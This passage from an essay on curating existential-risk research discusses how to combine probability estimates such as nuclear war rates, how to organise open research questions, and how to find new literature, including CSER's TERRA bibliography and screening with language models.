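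The sheet gives no reasons for these weights. A curator who uses weights should state the criteria for them, such as a documented method or a good record on questions that have since been settled, so that readers can substitute their own weights.

Weights should also allow for people influencing one another. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which the errors of any two estimators have the same correlation r. In that case n estimates are worth only this many independent ones:

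n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The eight entries carry as much information as about 1.8 independent estimates if r = 0.5, and 3.3 if r = 0.2. Nobody knows the real correlation, so the formula can't give exact weights, but it shows how sharply correlation reduces the information in a long list.

A rougher method is to group estimators who belong to the same circle and count each group as one estimate. Ord and MacAskill both worked at Oxford, where the 2008 survey also took place. If those three rows count as one, the arithmetic mean rises slightly, to 20.0%. That mean is based on six estimates, some of which may also have influenced one another.

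### Combining estimates of nuclear war

More people have estimated the chance of nuclear war than the chance of extinction, which makes it a natural place to try combining numbers. Luisa Rodriguez did so in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), written for a research organisation that studies how to do good effectively. She converted several kinds of evidence to yearly rates:

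| Evidence | Original figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | One nuclear war in 74 years | 1.4% |
| 2008 survey | 30% for a million deaths by 2100 | 0.39% |
| Lugar's survey | 20% over ten years | 2.21% |
| Good Judgment's forecasters | 1% before 2021 | 0.40% |

Her figure for the yearly chance of nuclear war, 1.1%, is the arithmetic mean of these rates. Their geometric mean of odds would be 0.84%. For a war between the US and Russia, she arrived at 0.38% a year from three inputs, which were 0.9% from a model of accidental war, 0.24% from a survey of national security experts and 0.01% from Good Judgment. The geometric mean of odds for these inputs would be 0.13%, about a third of her figure.

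Rodriguez acknowledged several problems with her method. She used a simple average because she was short of time, though she thought formal Bayesian updating, which revises a starting estimate as each piece of evidence comes in, would have been better. She knew that the risk in one year isn't independent of the risk in another. The historical rate is based on 1945, when only the US had nuclear weapons and so had no retaliation to fear. The report on the security experts contained typos and didn't make clear whether their forecast covered 20 years or 25. She assumed 20, but 25 would lower their rate from 0.24% to 0.19%.

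She also corrected the input for Good Judgment's forecast. She had first used 2%, the same figure Shulman reported in the 2018 forum thread, but got 1% when she recalculated the average from the individual forecasts. Rethink Priorities then lowered the overall rate from 1.17% to 1.1%. The post listed every input, so readers could follow the correction.

Aird later joined Rethink Priorities and built a separate database of nuclear risk estimates, which his slides use as an example of how to improve on a plain list. The plan was to gather every relevant estimate, sort them into categories, and extrapolate from each one to a few key quantities, such as the yearly chance of any nuclear conflict. This would give readers many estimates of each key quantity rather than just one.

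Converting a 20-year forecast to a yearly rate requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, such as a constant hazard rate. Converting the chance of a war to the chance of an existential catastrophe requires multiplying by an assumed second probability, such as Ord's 2%. The slides call for a transparent process so that readers can check these steps. Aird also asked his audience whether he should multiply whole distributions instead of point estimates, which suggests that the database's calculations used point estimates.

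The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is either 10% or 50%, and the chance that it ruins humanity's future is either 1% or 5%. Multiplying the averages, 30% and 3%, gives 0.9%. But if the two high values occur together and so do the two low ones, the true average is 1.3%. They may well occur together, because international tension, as 80,000 Hours points out, makes war more likely and also leads countries to build more warheads.

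In August 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, compared its results with earlier forecasts, including one result from the database. That result, 1.58%, was the highest figure in the comparison. It was credited to "Aird 2021" and described as an extrapolated median estimate of how much nuclear risk contributes to total existential risk by 2100. Estimates from the 2008 survey, Ord, and Pamlin and Armstrong were lower. The institute noted that each forecast was of a slightly different outcome and concluded that its own results fell within the range of earlier ones.

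I see two problems with using the 1.58% this way. It summarises other people's estimates, probably including some of those listed below it, so it isn't a separate opinion. It's also unclear from the description whether nuclear war adds 1.58 percentage points of risk or makes up 1.58% of the total. If the total were Ord's 17%, the second reading would give only 0.27 points. The institute's conclusion would hold without the figure, since the experts' 0.55% is below the survey's 1%.

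The database was also unfinished. Four months before the institute's comparison appeared, MichaelA (2023) listed it as a draft in *Nuclear risk, its potential long-term impacts, & doing research on that* and said that much of his nuclear work would probably stay incomplete because he had moved to other topics. But in a note on his original spreadsheet, Aird cited the nuclear database as an example of how someone could improve it, and offered to link to an improved copy.

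Another of his figures circulates with even less context. ERA Fellowship's *Nuclear Risk*, a web page for new researchers, cites a 2021 work by Aird for a yearly risk of nuclear conflict of around 1%. Next to it is an estimate of about half a percent a year from Joan Rohlfing, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but hers is for a "global catastrophic nuclear event", a much worse outcome than nuclear conflict in general.

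### Whether to want a single number

Existential-risk forecasts are harder to check than election forecasts, so there is less reason to rely on them instead of judging risks such as engineered pandemics and nuclear winter for oneself. Election forecasters make many predictions and soon find out how accurate they were. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and a forecaster who gives a low probability on a question about 2100 risks very little. Some long-range questions also attract few forecasters. When 80,000 Hours cited a Metaculus forecast of how many nuclear weapons will exist in 2075, only 19 people had contributed to it.

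The same guide has a table of eleven estimates of existential or extinction risk from nuclear war, which are hard to combine into one number. Most are converted to the period from 2024 to 2100. The converted figures have an arithmetic mean of about 2.4% and a median of 0.08%. Most of the mean comes from a 20% estimate that the guide derives from Denkenberger's yearly figure, which measured lost future potential, not the probability of a catastrophe. Four of the eleven rows summarise the same tournament in different ways. The guide's author doesn't average the table. He considers the tournament the most informative source, agrees with its participants who are more sceptical about nuclear winter, and settles on about 0.01%. This is a personal judgement, but he gives his reasons, so readers can dispute them.

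Aird's slides list further objections to collecting and combining estimates. The inputs may be noisy or biased, in which case the output will be too. Careless guesses can make people seem to disagree more than they do. Some readers of a summary may accuse the project of taking cranks seriously, and others may accuse it of "dangerously implying nuclear war is unlikely". CSER advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

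Some quantities are too broad to be worth estimating. In the unfinished draft *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk*, Aird (2021) called "How likely is nuclear war, and how bad would it be?" a bad question. A nuclear war could involve one detonation or tens of thousands, and deaths could range from thousands to billions. He suggested listing the important scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of each.

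These objections are strongest against pooling estimates of different events and much weaker against summarising many answers to the same question, so they don't rule out every average. A curator who publishes an average should also show the median, both means, the highest and lowest entries, and the converted figures behind them. Someone who only wants to rank two risks can often compare estimates from the same source instead of averaging. Ord put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, and in the 2008 survey the median estimate for extinction from AI was five times the median for nuclear war. The ratios differ, but AI ranks first in both, and neither comparison needs a conversion.

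Another way to avoid conversions is to collect new forecasts on one precisely worded question. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a notice for an October seminar, describes research that applies judgmental forecasting to wars causing at least 10 million deaths. If the question sets a threshold and an end date, all the forecasts are about the same event, but whoever reports the results still has to choose which average to use.

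## Collecting and organising open questions

Open questions are harder to arrange than estimates, which a curator can sort by cause, date or size. The same question may matter to several causes, and people word it differently. Some curators link to other people's lists, some build a tree in which small questions feed into larger ones, and some start from a decision someone has to make.

### A list of lists

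The method that takes the least work is to link to existing collections of questions. *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, posting as MichaelA, 2020) links to every collection Aird knew of, grouped by cause, with authors and years where he had them. By its last update, in December 2022, the directory had more than 80 links, including about 30 on AI and only one on global health and development. David Reinstein, co-founder of the research-evaluation group The Unjournal, commented that this gap was noticeable, since most individual donors in effective altruism give to global health. The counts reflect what Aird and his commenters had come across, so they are a poor guide to how open questions are distributed across causes.

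A directory like this takes little work to maintain. Readers pointed out missing lists in the comments, and Aird added them. It is also easy to reuse. In September 2020, a reader suggested that Effective Thesis, which helps students choose thesis topics, put the lists on its website and let people propose additions. Aird passed the idea on, and within three days Effective Thesis had more or less done both.

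Readers have to open each list and judge it for themselves. Aird had not read all of them, and beside one philosophy list he noted that he didn't know who had written it. He warned at the top of the page that some questions might no longer be open, but didn't identify which ones. He advised readers to pick one set that fits their skills or plans and ignore the rest.

Grouping by cause suits people who have already chosen a cause. A psychologist looking for a project would have to search at least three sections of the directory, because it lists psychology questions under general topics, longtermism and AI governance. 80,000 Hours later drew on the directory for an article that arranges questions by academic discipline, which is probably more useful to someone who has a degree but hasn't chosen a cause.

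### A tree of questions

Three months after the directory, Aird published *Crucial questions for longtermists* (MichaelA, 2020). In this collection he wrote out the questions themselves and broke the large ones into smaller ones that help to answer them.

He included a question only if the answer could change what longtermists do. They might disagree on it and follow different strategies as a result, some might think that learning more about it would change their plans, or some might seem never to have noticed it. He left out anything on which practically all longtermists agree. He also mostly set moral questions aside and took longtermism for granted. He used his judgement to set the level of detail, so the tree includes whether a nuclear attacker would aim at weapons or at cities, but not which cities.

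One branch starts from the topic of when to work or donate. Under it is the question of how "leverage over the future" will change, meaning roughly how much difference a given amount of money or effort can make to the long term. One question under that is how the neglectedness of longtermist causes (how few people put resources into them) will change. If many more donors are likely to arrive in the next 20 years, they will probably fund the best opportunities, so a donor today has a reason to give soon.

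The neighbouring questions show why this doesn't settle the matter. Donors may know more later about what works, which favours waiting. There may be brief windows of opportunity, which favours keeping money ready. People may also be biased towards thinking their own time is unusually important. A separate part of the branch covers how fast investments grow, how likely someone is to seize them, and whether the people who eventually spend the money would spend it as the donor wanted. Unlike a flat list, the tree shows someone who has only studied neglectedness what else the decision depends on.

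The tree took more work than the directory. Aird built on earlier writing by two colleagues at Convergence Analysis, and several other people commented on drafts. He also kept linked documents with notes and sources for each part. Some questions don't fit the tree's categories but still have to go somewhere. Aird put pandemics under emerging technologies, although some arise naturally, and explained in a footnote that he did so because engineered ones were his main concern.

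A tree this broad also extends beyond any one person's knowledge. One of its questions was how small a human population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. Seven weeks after publication, mike_mclaren, a commenter with a background in population biology, wrote that genetics was probably not the main danger. If a catastrophe left 10,000 people in about 100 scattered groups, they would at first keep much of the old population's genetic variation. Bad weather, chance deaths, and the loss of skills and equipment would be more likely to kill them. The tree had a question about how many people economic specialisation requires, but none about random fluctuations or fragmented habitat. Aird replied that he hadn't thought of including those factors because he knew little about the field.

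The tree seems most useful to people setting a strategy, or to newcomers who want to see how the arguments connect. Its questions are mostly too large for a single project and hard to ask precisely. Max Daniel, who had run internal surveys on similar questions at two research institutes, commented that deciding exactly what to ask was very hard and that respondents read the same wording differently. He suspected that many made up a number on the spot, but he still saw value in surveys that ask a carefully chosen group a few carefully chosen questions.

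### Starting from a decision

The Unjournal pays experts to publicly evaluate research in economics and other quantitative social sciences. Its *Pivotal questions* describes how staff first ask funders and research organisations which open questions most affect their choices. They then help to make a question precise, record what the organisation already believes, and pick two to five relevant papers. Experts evaluate the papers with the question in mind, and someone writes a report on what the evidence implies. Where possible, forecasters also predict the answer on a site such as Metaculus.

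The questions have to be measurable. The Unjournal's *Why "operationalizable questions"?* gives reasons including that a precise answer is more likely to be useful to the organisation and that it can be checked against forecasts. But a measurable question can be very different from what the funder wants to know. In one of The Unjournal's examples, a funder supports democracy because democracies may cope better with global catastrophes. As a proxy, the funder could ask by what percentage democracy reduces deaths from a natural disaster on the scale of a magnitude 7 earthquake, which researchers could answer from existing records. However, an earthquake is local and help arrives from outside, which might not happen in a worldwide pandemic, so a correct answer could still mislead the funder.

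The most fully described case is about meat grown from animal cells. In *Is Cultured Meat Commercially Viable?*, Reinstein and aemeader (2025) first asked how much extra funding for the technology would benefit animals, which is what a donor would ideally know. The answer depends on taste, law, population growth and much else, so they narrowed the question to production cost, on which there was already serious research with conflicting results. One analysis put the cost at about $6 a pound and another at $17–23. Reinstein and aemeader chose cost over price because a low price could mean either that everyone is buying the product or that a monopoly is selling a little of it to customers who won't pay more.

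Their final question is what cultured chicken will cost on average per edible kilogram in 2031, 2036 and 2051, in 2025 dollars, across all large plants in the world. Sub-questions cover the main costs, such as the nutrient liquid in which the cells grow. They also wrote down how the answer would affect the value of extra money, which is highest if competitive costs are possible but not assured, and lower if success is already very likely or very unlikely.

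This process is slow. According to *PQ*, the project's process log, The Unjournal contacted roughly 18 organisations under a grant that ran from November 2024 to August 2025. The team sketched 19 questions and chose four. They had trouble finding researchers who would commit to the work, and decided that the important questions were complicated enough to justify doing fewer of them. Organisations had suggested three of the four. The team proposed the fourth, on cultured meat, which had no partner organisation in July 2025, although several funders had said they were interested in it. Work on it has continued, and The Unjournal's *Get Involved* lists a workshop on 8 May 2026. The method suits a funder who has a specific choice to make on a topic that social scientists already study. Technical AI safety is mostly outside The Unjournal's remit.

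An easier way to find such questions is to look for people who have already said what would change their minds. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a searchable table of about 39 posts from the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site. Each row gives the post's crux (the belief its conclusion depends on) and what would make the author change position. The Unjournal also records how openly the author states the uncertainty, why the post matters, and a possible pivotal question if there is one. It rates each post's relevance and puts it on a shortlist or a longlist.

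Compiling the table took one or two hours with help from AI, or about two or three minutes a post. It is best treated as a list of leads. The Unjournal warns that coverage is patchy and that some entries will need correction. The table also leans towards AI safety, AI welfare and the choice between causes, so some rows probably can't become pivotal questions for an organisation that evaluates social science.

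### What a question entry should contain

A question alone gives a would-be researcher little to start from. In the original directory post, Aird suggested adding possible approaches, sub-questions, useful sources, drafts by people who had begun an answer, tags for the skills required, and prizes to each question. Several people could contribute to a prize, and everyone would see the total. He imagined a document, spreadsheet or wiki that many people would edit, since he didn't expect to have time to build it. By December 2021 he had given up plans to publish a fuller proposal, and he knew of nobody who had definitely picked a project from the directory and finished it.

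Aaron Gertler of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whom Aird consulted, thought such a list should show where research could resolve confusion, rather than record what different people believe. He also wanted it updated regularly with new questions and new sources for old ones.

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have built something close to a living database of open questions. The AI researcher Neel Nanda first listed problems in a series of posts, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A reader who wanted to see them all in one place, sorted by difficulty, made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, partly to help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A later version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds filters and uses three columns to avoid mixing different kinds of status. "Existing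 Work" lists finished posts and papers, "Currently Working On" lists drafts and people who intend to start, and "Help Wanted" lists people looking for collaborators or mentors. Names under "Currently Working On" should be dated, because otherwise someone who only intended to start could deter others for years.

The wording of the question matters as much as the other fields. The Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has organised many exercises in choosing research questions, and Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011), in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues*, set out eight criteria. A good question:

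- is answerable through a realistic piece of research;
- has a factual answer that doesn't depend on value judgements;
- fills an important gap in knowledge;
- is small enough for one research team;
- is more specific than a general topic;
- can't be answered with "it all depends";
- can't be answered with yes or no, unless it tests a precise statement;
- names a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome, if it is about the effect of doing something.

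The question from Aird's tree about the neglectedness of longtermist causes fails several of these. It covers a whole field, has no dates and doesn't say what to measure. A curator could turn part of it into an entry like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How much will philanthropic funders worldwide spend in 2031 on preventing engineered pandemics, in 2026 dollars? |
| Larger question | How will the neglectedness of longtermist causes change? |
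| Decision | Whether a donor should give $1 million now or invest it for five years |
| What would change it | Whether spending grows by more than about 28% from 2026 to 2031 |
| Sub-questions | What did funders spend each year from 2016? How much came from the largest one? Who plans to enter or leave? |
| Approach | Add up published grants, then ask forecasters about 2031 |
| Skills | Spreadsheets, and enough biology to classify grants |
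| Existing work | Links to earlier totals and unfinished drafts |
| Who is working on it | Name, contact details, start date, help wanted |
| Status | Open, partly answered or answered, with the date of the last check |
| Prize | Amount, deadline and judge, if there is one |

The 28% comes from a simple model which assumes that investments earn 5% a year after inflation, so $1 million grows to about $1.28 million in five years (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). It also assumes that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so that it halves when spending doubles. Waiting then does more good only if spending grows by less than 28% over the five years. The model ignores the other questions on the branch, including whether donors will know more by then, but a researcher can use it to judge how accurate the answer has to be. Within the model, a forecast of 5% or 200% growth would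 settle the donor's choice, but a forecast of 25% would be too close to 28% to settle it.

The entry loses part of the original question because it covers only one cause and leaves out governments, which may spend far more than philanthropists. Keeping the original question in its own field lets other people add the missing parts.

### Choosing questions as a group

Sutherland's method lets several dozen people decide which questions to include, whereas in the examples described so far one person or a small team decides. Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014) traces the method to a 2005 exercise to find the 100 ecological questions of most interest to British policy-makers. Only the policy-makers voted. The academics were there to help with wording and to point out questions that researchers had already answered.

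The organisers of such an exercise first decide on its scope and invite participants, who collect questions from their colleagues. The organisers sort these by theme and usually merge any that overlap. Participants then vote on the questions, often before they meet. At a workshop, small groups cut and reword the remaining questions, and the whole group settles the final list. All the participants can edit the resulting paper, and they normally become its co-authors.

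The numbers vary a lot:

| Exercise | Candidate questions | People who supplied them | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ecology | 1,003 | 654 | 100 |
| Global conservation | 2,291 | 761 | 100 |
| Global agriculture | 618 | about 200 | 100 |
| US conservation | 531 | 374 | 40 |
| Canadian conservation | 396 | 271 | 40 |

Sutherland and colleagues found that about 40 people is a comfortable upper limit for a full discussion, with 8 to 12 in each small group. Their biggest change was to the voting. In the first exercise, participants stuck coloured stars on a printed list in front of one another, but later groups mostly scored the questions individually beforehand. This should reduce the risk of an information cascade, since nobody can see which questions are already popular. Participants can also bring back questions that the group has dropped.

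In *80 questions for UK biological security*, Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a subject close to existential risk, to choose research priorities on disease, invasive species, bioengineering and the misuse of biology. A panel of six invited 59 experts in April 2019. The 41 who agreed to take part were each asked for 5 to 25 questions, and they consulted another 168 people, 60 of whom supplied questions directly. If everyone kept to the limit, participants submitted at most 1,025 questions, which were merged into 450.

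In June, 32 participants voted for the best tenth of the questions in each category they knew about. On average, about 17 people voted in each of the six categories. In July, 35 participants met in Cambridge for a day and sorted the remaining questions into 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze. In the final session they demoted 11 gold questions and promoted 11 others to gold, so the final list still had 80 questions, 18% of the 450.

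The group's choices look sensible in hindsight. Months before Covid-19 appeared, it picked a question about how to carry out a quarantine and get people to comply. But some questions meet the group's own standards better than others. A team could start comparing public perceptions of biological risks with expert assessments right away, but "How do we manage 'information hazards'?", about knowledge that could cause harm if it spread, is closer to a topic. Sutherland and colleagues had noticed that broad questions attract more votes and that groups tend to merge or widen questions. Kemp and colleagues knew of this problem, and their facilitators aimed for a mix of general and specific questions.

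A more serious limitation for anyone interested in existential risk is that the exercise had no special measures for finding highly neglected questions. Voting favours questions that many participants already recognise as important, so an unfamiliar route to extinction could easily be voted out. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a future workshop appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view. A workshop could also discuss every question that gets at least one vote, as the global conservation group did, although this left the group with 1,655 questions to discuss in two days.

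A group's list is easier to defend than one person's. When a government department asks why a question is on it, the organisers can point to the criteria, the votes and the authors from universities, agencies and industry. Sutherland and colleagues argue that this openness makes the result more legitimate. But a few people still have a lot of influence. The six people who chose the participants in the biosecurity exercise also ran the workshop sessions, and the group had no specialist in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. Kemp and colleagues are confident that a comparably diverse group would reach similar results, though nobody had repeated the exercise.

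The workshop alone took 35 working days of experts' time, and the paper came out 21 months after the invitations. Aird could add a question to his tree in minutes, and a population biologist pointed out one of its gaps for free. But that correction depended on the right person happening to read the post, whereas a workshop's organisers can invite experts in the fields they think they need.

The expense is probably worthwhile when a research funder or ministry will use the list to decide how to spend public money. A student choosing a thesis topic gains little from knowing that 35 people approved a question, and more from knowing who is already working on it. A curator could serve both groups by starting with the 80 questions and adding the missing fields, beginning with sub-questions for the broadest questions.

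## Finding new research to add

Aird's spreadsheet and question directory grew mainly when he came across something or a reader pointed out a gap in a comment. CSER tried to search for new work systematically with its bibliography, TERRA. In *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017), a call for volunteers, CSER explained that the amount of research meant finding the relevant part was taking longer and longer.

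### From keywords to a bibliography

In *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024) describe how TERRA worked. They started with a bibliography that stopped at 2013, from Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report. They ran its keywords through Scopus, a commercial index made up mostly of journal articles, and checked which publications in the bibliography the search had missed. If Scopus had a missed publication, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every suitable keyword was too general. The final list included "human extinction", "collapse of civilization" and "doom".

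Volunteers then read titles and abstracts in random order and labelled each publication relevant or irrelevant. Relevant publications had to be explicitly about a catastrophe that would kill at least about 10 million people, cause human extinction or end civilisation. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everyone qualified, but one on the geological traces of a past impact did not. Volunteers also tagged each relevant paper with the risks it discussed. The tags covered ten of the fifteen causes on CSER's list, leaving out five, including lasting totalitarian rule.

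The team used these labels to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They dropped publications without abstracts, trained the network on 80% of the rest, and kept the other 20% to test it. The network took the first 200 words of each abstract, turned each word into a set of numbers that reflect how it relates to the words around it, and calculated the probability that the paper was relevant.

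The system repeated the Scopus search every month and emailed participants the new papers that the network rated likely to be relevant. A paper entered the bibliography only after at least one person confirmed that it belonged there.

### How far the volunteers agreed

By 31 August 2018, the search had found 12,635 publications, and 51 people had assessed 10,001 of them. Nineteen of those people had assessed at least 500 each, which earned them an invitation to become co-authors. Of the assessed publications, 2,313 (23%) were judged relevant by at least one person.

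Two or more people had assessed 5,961 of the publications, and 1,722 of these had at least one vote for "relevant". Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56%, close to an even split (50%). Agreement on all 5,961 was 87%, because the assessors unanimously rejected most of them. The volunteers could recognise papers unrelated to existential risk, but they disagreed about where the subject ends. Only 628 papers had two or more votes in favour, so a rule requiring two would have removed almost two-thirds of the 1,722.

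Some of this disagreement probably came from the instructions, which told volunteers to include a paper if they were unsure. CSER later found that some participants had been too permissive, especially at first. It clarified the criteria and removed some irrelevant papers by hand.

Agreement also depended on the topic. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and threats from space. For war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and volcanoes, it was not significantly different from the average. Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some risks may be more central to people's idea of the field, and warned against neglecting the others. But the volunteers weren't a random sample of researchers, so another group might have chosen different papers. The downloadable bibliography therefore includes every paper with at least one vote in favour,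 and users who want a stricter list have to filter it themselves.

### Reading more or missing more

Recall is the share of relevant papers that a filter like this finds, and precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. If the filter finds 200 papers, including 80 of the 100 relevant ones, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Lowering the minimum probability a paper needs to pass the filter raises recall but usually lowers precision.

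In late August 2018, nobody had yet assessed 2,758 of the publications, and Shackelford and colleagues estimated that about 303 of these were relevant. They offered three settings:

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers to read | Relevant papers among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 11% | 2,758 | about 303 | 68 hours |
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | about 305 | 31 hours |
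| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | about 233 | 17 hours |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | about 122 | 6 hours |

The reading times assume 89 seconds a paper, the average for human screeners in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026). The 305 is slightly higher than the 303 only because the estimates come from different samples.

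Going from low to medium recall means reading about four more papers for each extra relevant one, and going from medium to high means reading about eight. Someone who needs a briefing by Friday would probably choose low recall and miss half the relevant papers, but a curator who wants a complete database would choose high recall, which misses about 4%, or roughly a dozen papers.

However, volunteers decided what counted as "relevant", and they often disagreed with one another. The 96% therefore measures how well the network reproduces their judgments. More labels don't seem to have helped much. CSER's *Machine Learning* gives figures, apparently from a later round of training, of 21% precision at high recall and 42% at low recall, both lower than in 2018.

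### What the search missed

The filter could only work on what the search found. Scopus was the only index the team could search automatically, and it has few books. Shackelford and colleagues give Rees's *Our Final Century* as an example of a book it lacks. Scopus also doesn't cover forum posts or podcast interviews, so TERRA would have missed the sources of many of the estimates in Aird's spreadsheet.

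The keywords also matched papers on other subjects. CSER's *All publications* lists one on whether people were scrolling for "data or doom" during Covid-19, one comparing Covid-19 with diabetes, and one on mass deaths of animals at the end of the Cretaceous. The last is close to the kind of geological study that the criteria exclude. It isn't clear whether a volunteer approved these papers or whether nobody had checked them.

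Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used a simpler search in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024, they looked in OpenAlex, a free index, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cite the same works, then discarded groups on other topics, such as the risk an illness poses to a patient. Discarding groups was much quicker than judging every paper, but it left some irrelevant ones. The search also missed research that bears on these risks without using either phrase. Jehn and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to study the field itself.

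They found that the literature had grown from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A curator could read 150 abstracts in under four hours, plus the time needed to weed out irrelevant results. One person with a free index may therefore be enough to find research that uses the field's own terms. A system like TERRA is more useful for the much larger literature on subjects such as crop failure or epidemics, where only a few papers deal with a global catastrophe.

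### The "Doomsday Database"

Shackelford and colleagues hoped that the bibliography would lead to a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each kind of risk. Readers could use it to compare risks, or to find risks that threaten the same system, such as the food supply, and so could be tackled together. Their model was Conservation Evidence, a project building a database of how well conservation measures work.

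They admitted that it was hard to see how to turn a list of papers into such a database, since someone would have to extract the evidence from each one. They suggested a separate database for each risk if a single one proved impossible. Nobody seems to have built the single database. Aird's spreadsheet covers many of the probabilities but has much less on impacts, and his unfinished nuclear database is probably the closest anyone has come to a database for one risk.

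TERRA itself no longer runs. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 17 updates from July 2019 to January 2021, with 2 to 21 papers in each. The system was still finding papers in November 2024, when one of CSER's lists included a conference paper on hypertext from that year. By April 2025, CSER had discontinued the tool and offered only past results for download. Yet in November 2025 the home page, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, still described monthly predictions of relevant papers. Anyone who relied on it could easily have concluded that research missing from the bibliography did not exist.

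### One author who keeps rewriting

A living literature review is an account of the research on a topic that its author keeps revising. In *What is a living literature review?*, Jehn describes his own review of research on societal collapse and promises to update it when he finds something that changes his conclusions. He finds papers through alerts, newsletters, conferences and the reference lists of other papers.

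In *April 2026 Updates* (2026), Jehn added six papers and reports to five older posts. One estimated that a nuclear war between the US and Russia could destroy about 3% of the world's industrial capacity but reduce industrial output by 24%. He summarised how the researchers reached this result and disclosed that he was one of them. Another compared inequality in the Roman, Han and Aztec empires. The most unequal empire was also the least stable, but Jehn warned that three cases are not very reliable evidence.

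This is much more useful to a newcomer than a list of titles, but the selection depends on what one person notices and finds interesting. Jehn has no written inclusion criteria like TERRA's, so nobody can estimate his recall. The works he added in April came out between 2022 and 2025, and he has a growing backlog of posts to update.

Readers know who is responsible for each judgement, and Jehn thanks 21 people by name for feedback. His project would presumably end if he lost interest or funding, but TERRA ended despite having more people.

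### Screening with language models

TERRA's network had to learn which papers were relevant from thousands of labels, whereas a large language model can apply the inclusion criteria directly. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 models with public weights on a real review with 42,981 records. The best combination of models had a recall above 95% with a precision of 45%, nearly twice TERRA's 24% at a similar recall. If these results carried over to TERRA's 2,758 unread papers, volunteers would have had to read about 640 instead of 1,258.

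It might not carry over, because the review's topic, computer methods for automating literature reviews, was much easier to define. When the researchers relabelled 250 records two to three months later, they made the same decision 99.6% of the time.

The most cautious combination found every relevant paper in the test, with a precision of 27.5%. But the researchers had found only 52 relevant papers in the sample of 2,000 from which they drew the test. They then ran this combination on the other 40,981 records, and it rejected 36,816. They checked a random 500 of the rejects and found two relevant papers. At that rate, the rejects would include about 147 relevant papers in total, compared with 1,767 that the models had found, and recall would be about 92%, not 100%. An estimate based on two papers is very rough, but anyone who uses a model for screening should also check a random sample of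 its rejects.

In Zabaleta and Lin's tests, asking the models to apply explicit criteria for including and excluding papers raised their F2 score by 28.8% compared with asking a generic question. F2 combines recall and precision but gives more weight to recall. A curator who writes clear criteria for volunteers can therefore use them for models too.

Huotala and colleagues found less encouraging results. They compared eight newer models with seven older ones on reviews in software engineering, using a score on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The newer models averaged 0.365, only slightly above the older models' 0.347. Scores varied more between reviews than between models. They concluded that models aren't ready to replace people.

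Results from other studies they cite also vary widely. Qiu and colleagues (2026) reported that models found every relevant paper in reviews of health technology while correctly rejecting 86–93% of the irrelevant ones. Behrouzian and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-5.1 found only 32–72% of the relevant papers. A model that did well on someone else's review may not do well on existential risk, so a curator should first test it on papers that people have already labelled.

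The papers that TERRA's volunteers labelled could also serve as training data. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model on data from a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its F1 score, another combination of recall and precision, rose by 81% over that of the original model, which may have been very poor. TERRA has more labels but also more disagreement among them, and a model would learn from both. CSER has acknowledged that language models may improve recall and precision together, but thought it might be too soon to adopt them.

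### Extracting what the papers found

After finding a paper, someone has to fill in a row of the database from it. Zabaleta and Lin found that models did much worse as the information became less clear-cut. The best accuracy for publication year was 97%. For a paper's computational methods, the overlap between the models' answers and the researchers' was only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest models found 30% of the evidence on how well a method had worked and 25% of the limitations.

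In a database of risk estimates, a model might copy Ord's 1 in 6 correctly but leave out his warning about how rough it is, and the row would still look complete to a reader. Zabaleta and Lin didn't test the best commercial models, which may do better. Even so, such omissions are a bigger obstacle to a Doomsday Database than screening, because a person can quickly reject an irrelevant paper but has to read the source to notice a missing caveat.

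### Wikis written by models

The Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk and other longtermist topics, already uses models for all its writing. Its creator generates the pages mostly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a basic page costs about $3–6. The wiki's *Entities & Pages* shows 564 pages for a list of 1,914 people, organisations and concepts.

The same table has columns for each page's quality score, its risk of hallucination (statements made up by the model) and how many of 13 coverage checks it passes. But no page had coverage data, and the hallucination column was blank even for the page on AI timelines, which had a quality score of 95 out of 100. Longterm Wiki also has a timetable for updating pages, though many updates were overdue in February 2026.

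The creator warns that a percentage without a citation may be Claude's own guess. Such a number doesn't belong in a database of expert estimates. Claude has probably learned from the same books and forum posts that the database already covers, so its guess would add little independent evidence. If a curator wants to record it, the estimator column should list "Claude" with the model version and date.

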